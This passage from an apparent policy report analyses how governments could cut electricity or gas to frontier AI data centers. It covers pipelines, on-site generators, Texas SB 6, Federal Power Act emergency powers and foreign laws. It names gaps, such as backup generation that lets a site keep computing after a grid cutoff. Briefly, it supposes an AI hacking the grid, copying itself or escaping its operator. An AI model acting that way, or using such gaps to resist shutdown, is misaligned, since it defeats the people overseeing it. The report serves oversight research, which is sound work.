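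That assumes the site can disconnect from the grid without shutting down. The grid keeps the frequency steady and supplies the surge of current that trips circuit breakers during a short circuit. A plant running alone has to do both, and it might shut down when it loses the grid if its operators have never practiced the switch.

The most common plan is to run on gas only until a grid connection arrives. Meta's site in El Paso, for example, will be off the grid for its first five years. A disconnection order has no effect during that time. After that, its effect depends on whether the generators stay at the site. If the owner keeps them as backup, the site can switch back to gas and run for as long as gas is delivered, rather than for the two days that stored diesel would last. If the generators are moved to another project, the site is as vulnerable to a grid cut as any other.

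### How much is running and how much is only planned

About 2 GW of on-site gas plants were running at data centers in 2026. The plans are far larger, and the totals vary widely.

Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gives a worldwide count by the research group BloombergNEF. Cleanview's report covers the US in both its February edition, *Bypassing the Grid*, and its summer edition. Haubert's *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (2026) describes a forecast by the energy data company Enverus. Axios cites a stricter count by the risk analysis firm Occam Edge, and Martos (2026) cites a broader one by Global Energy Monitor.

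| Source | What it counts | Running | Planned or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, February 2026 | US data centers that plan their own power | not given | 56 GW at 46 sites |
| Bloomberg Law, March 2026 | On-site gas plants at data centers worldwide | 2 GW | 114 GW in 115 projects |
| Axios, July 2026 | Projects that rely mainly on on-site power | not given | 10.6 GW in 12 projects |
| Thomas, summer 2026 | US data centers that plan their own power | 2 GW | about 90 GW at 59 sites |
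| Haubert, August 2026 | US data center demand that on-site plants will serve, 2026–2030 | not given | 22.5 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | US gas plants built mainly for data centers, on site or dedicated to them | not given | 189 GW |

Much of the gap comes from how each source treats announced projects. Cleanview's summer total includes everything developers have proposed, and 60% of it has no permit yet. Enverus counts only what it expects to be built, so its figure is much lower.

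Enverus also counts demand, while most of the others count generating capacity. Sites build extra capacity to cover breakdowns and maintenance. Enverus expects industrial sites of all kinds to need 31.6 GW of plants to serve 25.5 GW of demand, or about 24% extra.

The definitions also differ. Global Energy Monitor includes plants that serve data centers without being behind their meters, while Occam Edge leaves out sites where on-site power is only a supplement. The date matters too, since Cleanview's total rose by 34 GW between its two editions.

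The amount of gas power capacity "under construction" depends on the definition. Thomas counts about 1.1 GW if the power plant itself must be under construction, but about 7.8 GW if it includes sites where work on any part of the data center has begun. The second figure is close to BloombergNEF's 7.5 GW.

A permit isn't strong evidence that a plant will be built. Holbrook and colleagues report that a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in Texas got its air permit in under a month for a $900 fee. They put more trust in binding equipment orders and count 75 GW of them. That total is hard to reconcile with Enverus's forecast unless many of the machines arrive late, end up as spares or go to canceled sites. Cleanview expects between 5 and 13 GW to be running by the end of 2027, depending on delays.

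For now, on-site gas protects only a small part of the industry. S&P Global reports a projection that utilities will supply 82.9 GW to US data centers and cryptocurrency mines in 2026, compared with roughly 3 GW of computing that will run on on-site power by the end of that year. But leading AI companies account for a large part of that 3 GW and of the on-site capacity that will follow. OpenAI's Shackelford County campus has 1.4 GW of computing capacity, and Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. Government plans based on today's grid-connected sites could be out of date within a year or two.

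Technical trouble could push some of these companies back toward the grid. Axios reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment. The energy investor Jigar Shah calls off-grid power "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and doubts that much of the forecast capacity will be built.

### Colossus

xAI's Colossus 1 and 2, near Memphis, had about three-quarters of the on-site generating capacity running in the US in mid-2026. xAI began bringing in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and had powered its first cluster of chips by early September. By mid-2026 the two sites had 1,498 MW of gas turbines. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images show nearly 60 of these turbines.

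Colossus 1, which sells computing to Anthropic, had no grid connection at first but has one now. A disconnection order would have had no effect in the summer of 2024, but it could cut off the site's grid power today. Whether that would stop the chips depends on how many turbines are still available there.

Colossus 2 still relies on gas turbines. The data center is in Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the border, and its power plant is on the other side, in Southaven, Mississippi. Neither state's regulators have authority across the border, so only a federal order would clearly cover both the turbines and the chips. Mississippi let the turbines run without an air permit for up to 12 months as temporary equipment, a decision that opponents are challenging in federal court. In March 2026 the state approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity.

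### Project Jupiter

Oracle and OpenAI are developing Project Jupiter, a campus at Santa Teresa, New Mexico. Oracle's *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico* (2026) describes gas-fired power that will run independently of the local grid. The first design used turbines and diesel generators. After the public submitted more than 7,000 comments on the air permits, the developers withdrew the permits in April 2026 and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells.

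The fuel cells need a new pipeline. Transwestern, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Energy Transfer, wants to build and operate a 17.77-mile branch line, 24 inches in diameter, according to the Federal Register (2026). The Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline* gives its flow as about 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. The advocacy group Public Citizen told federal regulators that the line's only use is to supply Project Jupiter.

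Federal land officials approved 16 miles of the Green Chile gas pipeline's route after a 14-day review. The State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross only about 0.63 miles of state land, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *BLM Approves Green Chile Gas Pipeline for New Mexico Data Center*. In July the state's land commissioner refused again, citing the small revenue and environmental concerns, as D'Ammassa (2026) reports in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*. Staff at FERC, the federal energy regulator that has to approve the line, had filed their own protest in April, and the state's attorney general challenged FERC's review in October.

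Transwestern has moved the start date from August 2026 to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May and full supply only in mid-2028.

Officials held up a 2.45 GW campus by refusing permission for less than a mile of pipe, which shows how much an off-grid site depends on one gas line. The case is limited evidence, though, because the site hadn't opened and none of the officials involved was trying to stop an AI project over what its AI could do.

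### The company that controls the valve

Most on-site plants get gas through a lateral, a branch line that runs from a larger pipeline to one customer. The lateral's operator can stop the flow by closing a valve. Bisnow, a property news outlet, describes gas pipelines as a single point of failure for off-grid data centers.

Fewer than one in 650 gas customers loses supply in a given year, according to the American Gas Association's *Fueling the AI Era*. Even allowing for the association's interest in selling gas, that figure is a good reason to trust the supply in ordinary times. It has no bearing on a deliberate cutoff, because closing a valve stops the gas however reliable the pipeline is.

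Closing a gas valve also causes less trouble elsewhere than opening a circuit breaker. A pipeline holds a lot of gas under pressure, so when a customer stops drawing gas, the pressure rises over minutes or hours and the operator has time to adjust. If the site is off the grid, its shutdown can't disturb the grid.

The operator is usually a separate company from the AI project. Energy Transfer will run Project Jupiter's gas line and has contracted to supply Nexus Hubbard, a planned AI campus in Texas. S&P Global reports that the pipeline company Williams is building both the gas line and the power plant for Meta at Eagle Mountain, Utah. One order to Williams could therefore cover both. At other sites, firms such as VoltaGrid sell power from plants they own and run, so a government could instruct them instead of the AI company.

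Cutting power to a site with both a gas pipeline and a grid connection takes two orders, one to stop the gas and one to cut the grid supply. The table shows how much power a site that needs 1,000 MW would have left after each order alone. The first three arrangements come from Holbrook and colleagues. The figures for all four assume that the site can run apart from the grid and has no other backup.

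| On-site gas plant | Grid connection | Left after a grid cut | Left after a gas cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 250 MW |
| 1,200 MW | none | 1,000 MW | 0 MW |

The second site is the hardest to stop, because neither order alone would reduce its computing at all. For a site like that:

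binding time = time until the later of the two cuts + time that on-site reserves last

An off-grid site is the easiest to stop if a government can control its gas supplier, because the developers gave up a second power supply to start sooner.

### How much gas a site can store

Gas takes up far more room than diesel, so sites rarely store much of it. Nexus Hubbard has contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of piston engines. At that rate, a 1 GW site would burn 200 million cubic feet a day. Fuel cells are more efficient and would use about 163 million for the same output, based on Project Jupiter's figures.

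The pipe itself holds some gas beyond a closed valve. How long it lasts is roughly:

time (hours) = volume of the pipe × pressure in atmospheres ÷ gas burned per hour

Project Jupiter's branch line would have a volume of about 295,000 cubic feet. At 50 atmospheres, for example, it would hold nearly 15 million cubic feet of gas, measured at atmospheric pressure. The campus would use almost 17 million cubic feet an hour at full power, so if Transwestern closed the valve at the far end of the line, the remaining gas would last less than an hour. The fuel cell design also removed the diesel generators. Unless Oracle adds other backup, Project Jupiter could be one of the quickest large sites to stop.

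A site can store more gas by liquefying it, which shrinks it about 600-fold. A day's supply for 1 GW would then take up 2 to 2.5 million gallons in insulated tanks, compared with 1.7 million gallons for diesel. Storing several days of fuel this way is possible but expensive, and the tanks would be easy to spot.

The gas industry keeps its bulk reserves underground, often in salt caverns thousands of feet deep. Fortune (2025) reports industry estimates that companies are planning only about half the new storage they will need. Stored gas protects a data center if wells freeze or a distant pipeline fails, but it usually reaches the site through the same branch line as the rest of the supply, so closing the valve on that line cuts it off too.

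### Trucks, diesel and nearby wells

An operator that lost its pipeline could try to bring gas in by truck. Oracle has supplied a data center in Salt Lake City this way for more than a year and may do the same at Project Jupiter (Gentin, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*, 2026, citing Bloomberg). Trucked gas costs about four times as much as pipeline gas, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, but a leading project could afford it.

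The number of trucks needed is a bigger obstacle. The fuel company Certarus has a contract to supply compressed gas to a 60 MW data center project near Salt Lake City. If each truck carried 400,000 cubic feet, an illustrative figure, a site that size would need 25 to 30 deliveries a day. A 1 GW site would need 400 to 500, and Project Jupiter about 1,000. Trucks could keep part of a large campus running, but a government that had already ordered the pipeline closed could extend the order to the trucks.

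Dual-fuel plants can burn either gas or diesel, but Bloom's fuel cells can't run on diesel. If the gas stops, a dual-fuel site can run until its diesel tanks are empty, probably one to three days if they are as large as those at grid-connected sites. Many gas-powered sites have separate diesel generators instead, including Vantage's data center in Sterling, Virginia, which has run entirely on its own turbines since September 2025.

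Nearby wells undermine a gas cutoff more than truck deliveries do. Bracewell (2025), a law firm, reports that the oil and gas producer Diamondback Energy is looking for data center partners in the Permian Basin of Texas. A site supplied by a neighboring producer might not depend on a big pipeline company. Some Texas developers also build their own gas lines. Crusoe, which built the Abilene site, filed to build one there, so the company that controls the last valve may be the project's own partner. An order to cut off the gas would then have to go to the operator of the pipeline that feeds the private line, or to the producer.

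A 1 GW site that takes gas directly from wells would probably need many of them, along with pipes to collect the gas and equipment to clean it, since engines and turbines tolerate only a limited range of gas quality. The wells, pipes and equipment are visible, fixed in place and subject to state regulation. The site would still have a supplier that could be ordered to cut off the gas, although that company would be harder to find and perhaps less willing to obey.

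### Who can order gas cut off

Some customers buy gas under interruptible contracts, which let the pipeline company reduce deliveries when capacity runs short. Enchanted Rock's *Building Data Center Resiliency with Strategic Site Selection* advises data centers to avoid these contracts because gas utilities give homes priority. A firm contract guarantees a daily quantity, and a leading project would normally want one. A pipeline company that cut off a firm customer without a legal order could face a large claim for damages.

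The main federal emergency powers over natural gas date from 1978. The president may declare a supply emergency after finding that a severe national or regional shortage exists or is imminent and endangers high-priority uses such as heating homes (U.S. Code's *Declaration of emergency*). The president can then order gas allocated to interstate pipelines and local gas companies for those uses. These orders override conflicting state and local programs.

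A related section of the U.S. Code comes closest to what a government would need. In a gas emergency, it lets the president stop some power plants and other large facilities from burning gas. Congress designed this "emergency conversion" section, as its title calls it, to switch plants from gas to oil where they could burn both, so that the gas could go to homes. If the president used it on a dual-fuel data center, the site would switch to diesel and the chips would keep running.

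FERC regulates interstate pipelines, including the rules for which customers lose gas first in a shortage. State regulators oversee pipelines that stay within one state. In Texas, the regulator is the Railroad Commission, which oversees oil and gas. It also ranks customers by priority for keeping gas in a shortage, with homes near the top and power plants not far below. The operator of a data center's private plant might try to claim a power plant's place in that ranking.

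All these powers depend on a shortage. A president who declared one on a mild day to stop a training run would risk a lawsuit and might well lose it. A real shortage could give officials a lawful reason to cut a data center's gas, but it would come at the same time as a dangerous AI only by chance. I think this is the weakest part of the case for gas as a second way to shut down a data center. A gas cutoff could work within hours, but officials may need a new law to order one.

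FERC or a state regulator might approve a pipeline on the condition that its operator stop deliveries to a named site when a specified official orders it, if existing law allows such a condition. However, federal policy is moving toward fewer obstacles to approval. *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects* (Howland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 FERC proposed making gas pipelines easier to approve.

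### Nuclear and solar power

Stopping fuel deliveries to a site with its own nuclear reactor could take as long to work as a chip embargo, because reactors typically refuel only every 18 to 24 months. A government would have to act through the reactor's license instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down, but its authority concerns nuclear safety and security, so the danger of a nearby AI project might not be sufficient grounds. Many existing reactors also rely on the grid to power safety equipment, and losing that connection could force them to shut down. New reactors for AI sites are years away. Fermi America has announced four for its Texas campus, with 4.5 GW of capacity, but Thomas reports that they are years from getting permits and that the first 2 GW there will run entirely on gas. Meta has a deal for a reactor campus that might open around 2030, but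 the plants under construction for its Ohio site will burn gas.

Solar panels and batteries need no fuel supplier, so a government would have to order the site's owner to cut the power. Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run a small data center in Nevada on used car batteries and 12 MW of solar panels, with the grid as backup. They reported 99.2% availability over seven months. If the panels average a quarter of their maximum output, they supply about 3 MW around the clock, and a 1 GW site would need more than 300 times as many panels.

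## Who has the legal power to order a disconnection

American officials can cut a data center's grid power during an electricity shortage, but few of their powers clearly apply if the only emergency is a dangerous AI project. In 2026 the federal government used its main emergency power to let a grid operator switch data centers to their own generators, which keeps the chips running. A state governor's disaster powers, which don't depend on a shortage, may be the closest fit in American law.

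| Power | Who gives the order | When it applies | Could it cover a dangerous AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Secretary of energy | Electricity emergency or war | Doubtful outside a shortage or a war |
| Federal Power Act, section 215A | Secretary of energy, after the president identifies an emergency | Attack on the grid, or imminent danger of one | Only if the AI threatens the grid |
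| Texas Senate Bill 6 | ERCOT, through the utility | Grid emergency | No |
| Texas Disaster Act | Governor | Threat of widespread harm from almost any cause | Probably, but untested |
| Curtailment contract | Utility or grid operator | Whatever the customer agreed to | Only if the contract provides for it |
| Alex Sobel's amendment in Britain | Minister | AI emergency | Yes, if it becomes law |

### Section 202(c) and the orders for PJM

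Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the secretary of energy the main federal power over electricity in an emergency. He can use it during a war, or after finding an emergency caused by "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", a shortage of electricity, a shortage of power plants or lines, or "other causes". He can then require whatever generation, delivery or transmission he judges will best meet the emergency.

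The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) is an example of how the power works. On May 17, 2026, during unusually hot weather, PJM told the department that it expected less than 5,800 MW of reserves at the next day's peak. It asked for authority to make data centers use their backup generators instead of grid power. The department issued the order on May 18.

For three days, PJM could direct data centers and other large customers to run their generators as a last resort, and could call on utilities to help carry out the instruction. It could do so just before or during the highest level of energy alert, when grid operators may cut off ordinary customers. PJM had received the same authority for about a week from January 26, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), and the department granted it again from September 1 to 8.

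An AI site with enough generators to power its full load could obey these orders without losing any computing capacity. The May order also exempted backup generators that serve critical needs, including those at defense facilities, so a project with military customers might claim an exemption.

The orders do show that the federal government can act quickly. PJM got the May order a day after applying and the September order on the day it applied. The time to issue an order in the formula for binding time could therefore be a day or less, at least when the department already agrees with the request and has a similar order to copy.

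A secretary who wanted to stop a dangerous AI project when electricity was plentiful would have to rely on the words "other causes", and the argument would be weak. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before it, and everything else on this list concerns the supply of electricity. The section also lets the secretary order that electricity be supplied but doesn't mention stopping it. The secretary could perhaps order a utility to deliver the site's power to other customers, but those customers would have to need it.

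But the department has already read the section broadly. Since May 2025 it has used the section to keep open old coal plants that their owners planned to close, although critics said there was no real emergency. In a war, the secretary wouldn't have to find a shortage.

A legal challenge might come too late to prevent a short order from taking effect. The Federal Power Act requires objectors to ask the Department of Energy for a rehearing before they go to court. The department says it granted a rehearing request on PJM's winter order on February 4, two days after the order had expired.

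### Section 215A and attacks on the grid

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. This can be a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm or a physical attack that seriously harms the reliability of important parts of the grid, or the imminent danger of such an event. The secretary of energy can then order emergency measures to protect or restore the grid, without notice or a hearing.

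An AI system that was breaking into utilities' control software would fit this definition well. The secretary could order the utility to disconnect the data center running it, since that would protect the grid. He might also be able to order the data center to shut down its own generators. Section 215A covers owners, operators and users of critical grid equipment, and a site that draws a gigawatt from the high-voltage network is arguably a user. If so, section 215A would solve the problem of on-site power that section 202(c) leaves open.

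Each order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can reissue it if the president makes a new determination. Diesel at a large site would last only about a day and a half, so the time limit wouldn't matter much at first.

However, the section covers only dangers to the grid. An AI that was helping someone design a biological weapon, or copying itself onto other companies' computers, could be extremely dangerous without threatening the grid. Officials could argue that any AI skilled enough at hacking puts the grid in imminent danger, but they would need evidence that an attack was likely.

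The same gap exists in Horn's proposal for regulators to require kill switches because data centers can destabilize the grid. A rule based on that risk would let officials disconnect a site when its demand swings dangerously, but it wouldn't give them a lawful reason to disconnect one whose demand was steady.

### General emergency laws

A president can declare a national emergency over almost anything, but under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 a declaration activates only the powers that Congress has granted in other statutes. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, but the Department of Energy still cited section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act as its authority for its orders to the grid operator PJM.

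A president who ordered a disconnection without a statute authorizing it would be taking a legal risk. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. An AI company or its utility would cite that case against the order. However, the Court ruled about eight weeks after the seizure, so a legally doubtful order could stop a training run long before the Supreme Court decided the case, unless a lower court suspended the order first.

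Several federal statutes come closer, but none fits well:

- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense. During California's energy crisis in January 2001, the federal government used it to make suppliers keep selling gas to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. A president could try to allocate electricity away from an AI project, but the Act's purpose is to get goods to those who need them for defense, and its main powers lapse unless Congress renews them.
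- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. It would be easier to use against a foreign company's data center in the US than against an American one.
- Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or a threat of war. Lawyers have long disagreed about how far it covers the internet. If it covered AI data centers, the order could go directly to the site, and having its own generators would give the site no excuse to keep running.

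States have broader authority than the federal government to protect public safety, and some of their disaster laws reflect this. The Texas Disaster Act of 1975 defines a disaster as the occurrence or imminent threat of widespread or severe harm from any natural or man-made cause, including a "cybersecurity event". After declaring a disaster, the governor can commandeer private property if he finds this necessary to cope with it.

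A dangerous AI could plausibly meet that definition even if the grid was working normally. The governor could then take control of a utility's breakers, or of the data center and its generators. The declaration would last 30 days unless he renewed it. The state would probably owe compensation, which could be large because a day of New Carlisle's computing is worth perhaps $39 million.

Nobody has used the law this way, and a court might doubt that the harm was imminent, especially if officials couldn't describe how it would happen. But the governor's lawyers wouldn't have to argue that a problem with AI was really a problem with electricity, as lawyers relying on section 202(c) would.

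Under ordinary utility rules in Texas, a utility can also disconnect a customer without notice when it knows of a dangerous condition, for as long as the condition lasts. The rule is meant for hazards such as faulty wiring, and a utility that applied it to an AI model would be taking a large legal risk. Given this precedent, though, lawmakers could make danger to the public grounds for disconnection without inventing a new kind of rule.

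A government that owns a utility can give it instructions as its owner as well as its regulator. The federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), and the president nominates its board. The TVA generates power for most of Tennessee and sells it to the city utility in Memphis, where Colossus is. The TVA would still have contracts to honor, though, and Colossus would still have its turbines.

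### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has the most explicit law on cutting off data centers. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which some people in the industry call a kill-switch law, took effect in June 2025. It contains two mandatory powers that cover different sites, and only one of them requires the customer to stop using electricity.

The stricter power covers customers who connect directly to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025, whatever their size. Before connecting such a customer, the utility must have a procedure for curtailing it during load shedding and any equipment this requires. The utility should coordinate the cut with the customer beforehand where feasible. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.

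The law firm Butler Snow, in *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*, reads the law as making all the noncritical large customers it covers subject to curtailment in any mandatory load shedding. The law doesn't cover sites that connected earlier, which probably include the first buildings at OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

The milder power covers new or expanded sites above 75 MW, a threshold that the Public Utility Commission of Texas can lower. If a site's backup generators can serve at least half of its demand and can't export power to the grid, the site must tell its utility about them. When ERCOT has used nearly all the emergency resources it can buy in the market, it can tell the utility to make the site either run those generators or reduce its demand. The customer chooses which, and an AI company would presumably run the generators to keep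 computing.

It isn't clear whether a site whose generators cover only half its demand could run them and keep drawing the other half from the grid. The law also doesn't permit violations of emissions limits, so a site near the limit in its air permit might have to use less power instead.

A third program is voluntary. ERCOT pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce their demand in an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. Customers can do this by switching to backup generation, according to Utility Dive.

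None of these powers applies to an AI emergency, because each depends on trouble with the grid. But ERCOT already requires disconnect devices at large sites that it can have operated remotely, and these would work just as well in an AI emergency. The legislature could extend the law to such emergencies by requiring the utility to use the same breakers and barring the site from switching to backup generation. It could also drop the 2025 cutoff date, since the most advanced projects may be using older sites.

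Even an amended law might not apply to a site with no grid connection. Utility Dive quotes ERCOT as saying such facilities would generally fall outside its process for connecting customers, though they might still have to register with the state commission.

### The Crusoe order

Senate Bill 6 also regulates new large customers that set up behind the meter of an existing power plant. If a data center takes electricity that the plant used to send to the grid, everyone else has less, so the state commission can attach conditions to the arrangement. ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposal, and the commission then has 60 days to decide.

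E&E News' *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm* reports that the commission approved the first of these arrangements 5–0 in April 2026, and that regulators indicated the data center could lose service in an emergency with an hour's notice or less. The second decision, on July 24, addressed in more depth how much of a site the state can cut off, as White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* details.

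The developer Crusoe, in partnership with Google, planned a 260 MW AI data center at the Goodnight wind farm in Armstrong County. The wind farm can produce 265.5 MW, and another Crusoe data center of about the same size was already due to connect there. ERCOT wanted both data centers, which total 525.5 MW or about twice the wind farm's capacity, to disconnect in an emergency.

The companies called this double counting. They argued that the state should be able to take back only what the wind farm had stopped supplying to the grid, and that the first data center's obligation already covered that amount. ERCOT replied that developers could otherwise pair a huge data center with a small power plant and leave most of the data center's demand exempt from emergency orders.

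The commission agreed with ERCOT because if only the first data center shut down, the second would use the wind farm's electricity behind the meter, and none would reach the grid. The new data center must therefore disconnect completely from ERCOT's system within 30 minutes of an instruction. ERCOT should also give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". If the 30 minutes start after that notice, the process would take 90 minutes. Without notice it would take 30, and the operator can volunteer to respond in 10, according to Construction Dive.

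Crusoe warned that shutting down in 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. Crusoe's objection suggests that it expected its computers to stop, or at least that it couldn't count on backup power for all of them. If so, a disconnection would halt computing at this site within an hour or two, much sooner than at a site like New Carlisle.

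The site could become harder to stop because developers are building 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines on the wider property. The order requires the data center to disconnect from the grid, so if the owner later connected it to those turbines, the data center might comply and keep computing. White & Case suggests the 30-minute rule could indirectly encourage long-lasting batteries and power systems fully separate from the grid.

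The commission's conditions attach to the equipment and bind future owners. That would be useful in a rule for AI, because a company couldn't escape the conditions by selling the data center to a subsidiary. But Senate Bill 6 allows only conditions that are necessary for the grid's reliability, so the commission probably couldn't use this part of the law to require a shutdown over what a model might do.

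In August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting for a grid connection, and ERCOT postponed the next phase of its study of them. That delayed new sites but did not affect the chips in existing ones.

### PJM's plan and what it left to the states

PJM tried to get a standing power to curtail data centers through its own rules. *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans* (Howland, 2026) reported the proposal in late July. According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), it would have let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid ran short. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* puts the threshold at 50 MW.

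FERC rejected all but two small parts of PJM's plan for connecting large loads on October 9. It found that curtailing large customers who lacked matching new generation would intrude on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

The jurisdiction problem arises because American law divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to companies that resell the power. States regulate retail sales to the final customers, which usually include data centers. In an earlier case about PJM, FERC affirmed that states have "exclusive authority" over the specific terms of retail sales, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. Deciding which retail customers lose power first looks a lot like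 setting those terms.

The Federal Power Act forbids undue preferences between customers. In a shortage, PJM would have cut off a data center without matching generation before one that had it, even if both put the same strain on the grid. An AI shutdown rule that singled out one company might also face a discrimination objection, though its supporters could answer that the company's AI posed a danger that other customers' computers didn't.

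Even if FERC had approved the plan, it would have been a poor way to stop a leading AI project, because it covered new sites and applied during shortages. A company could also have avoided being disconnected first by bringing its own generation, which would have made its site harder to stop by cutting off grid power.

FERC's ruling leaves the issue largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Indiana could write rules for data centers in New Carlisle, and Virginia could write rules for its own, but neither state's rules would apply in the other. To cut power to a training run spread across several states, a government would need to coordinate several orders or find a federal power that applied to all the sites.

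State control also has an advantage in an AI emergency. A state legislature could allow a cutoff to protect the public, even if the grid's reliability isn't at risk, and require the utility to carry it out. The company might challenge such a law as interfering with interstate commerce. The Trump administration, which set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, might join the case.

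PJM can't avoid the problem by turning data centers away. In March 2026, FERC denied a complaint seeking to establish PJM's authority to refuse large new customers, according to RTO Insider. FERC was already considering the issues in other cases. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland 2026) reports that in November, PJM proposed studying new large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, and that other grid operators' proposals included more flexible demand and rules for bringing new supply.

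### Curtailment by contract

A customer can agree to disconnections that a regulator might struggle to impose. FERC has ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service to data centers that share a connection with a power plant and are willing to limit what they draw from the grid, according to the National Law Review. In exchange for accepting smaller or less certain deliveries, the customer gets access to the grid on terms that suit it better.

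In 2019, Quebec's energy regulator set aside 300 MW for new customers that use computers for blockchains, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies. These customers had to accept interruptions of up to 300 hours (12.5 days) a year when Hydro-Québec, the province's public utility, needed the power. The terms exist to save electricity when demand is high, mainly on cold winter days, and don't give the utility a right to judge what its customers' computers are doing.

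A government could ask for a broader clause in which the AI company agrees that its utility may disconnect it when a named official declares an AI emergency, and that it won't run its generators while disconnected. This would settle in advance many of the questions that make the other powers slow or uncertain, including who gives the order and whether backup power is allowed. The utility would also have less reason to fear a claim for damages, since its customer would have consented.

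Companies might accept the clause in return for a faster connection. Crusoe set a loose precedent when it accepted a duty to disconnect in order to get power sooner. But the bargain works only when a company needs something. A project whose main campus already has a firm contract has little reason to reopen it, and one that plans to generate all its own power can refuse.

### Powers outside the US

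The clearest proposal for shutting down data centers because of AI is Sobel's amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister direct the data center itself, so a site with its own generators couldn't legally keep running if ordered to shut down. But Parliament would have to accept the amendment and the government would then have to write the regulations, so the power wouldn't exist on the day the bill passed.

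The bill already included a narrower power when the government introduced it in November 2025. That power would let a minister direct regulated companies, including operators of larger data centers, to deal with threats to their networks that endanger national security. It could cover an AI system that had taken over the computers it ran on. It would less clearly cover a model whose owners were in full control but using it recklessly.

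British ministers also have general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens national security. Threats to life and to energy, communications or health services count. The regulations can authorize the confiscation of property, so they could probably authorize a disconnection. They lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and ministers must show that existing laws aren't good enough. Like the Texas Disaster Act, this law could work in an AI emergency even though it was written for other disasters.

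Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, as amended, already covers many data centers. It lets the government direct the operator of a critical facility to do something, or stop doing it, in response to a serious incident that affects the facility. The government generally has to show that the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. An AI that had escaped its operator's control might qualify, but a company deliberately training a dangerous model might not.

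Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power covers what the company offers on the market, but not its electricity supply. A company could withdraw a model from its customers and keep using it for research on the same chips.

China's authorities face fewer legal obstacles because the state owns the main grid companies. In June 2021, as part of a national campaign against cryptocurrency mining, officials in Sichuan province ordered power companies to stop supplying 26 named sites suspected of mining within about two days. Officials could presumably do the same to an AI data center if the central government wanted to stop a project it may regard as a national priority.

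## Whether utilities and grid operators would carry out the order

Utility staff can disconnect a large customer within minutes, and they very probably would if the order came from an authority they already obey, for a reason their rules recognize. An order to stop an AI project would be new to them. They would be more likely to call their company's lawyers than to refuse, which could delay the cutoff by hours or days. A utility obeys the government of the country it operates in, so neither the US nor China can order a power cut at the other's domestic AI sites.

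### How quickly staff can cut power

Texas utilities made the largest deliberate power cut in American history in February 2021. At about 1:20 a.m. on February 15, with power plants failing in the cold, ERCOT ordered them to drop 1,000 MW of demand. It raised the figure several times as the grid's frequency fell, and by about 2 a.m. the total was 10,500 MW, enough to power more than eight campuses the size of New Carlisle. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed that low for nine minutes, many power plants would have started disconnecting automatically.

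Published figures for the peak of the power cuts range from 10,500 to about 20,000 MW because they describe different hours. ERCOT reported a peak of 10,500 MW on the first morning, but the cuts kept growing. They peaked at about 20,000 MW later that day, according to ERCOT's later account and a joint report by FERC and NERC. The first-morning figure is better evidence of how fast utilities can act.

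The utilities kept cutting power even though the harm was severe, and none is known to have refused. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and Texas later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from the cold.

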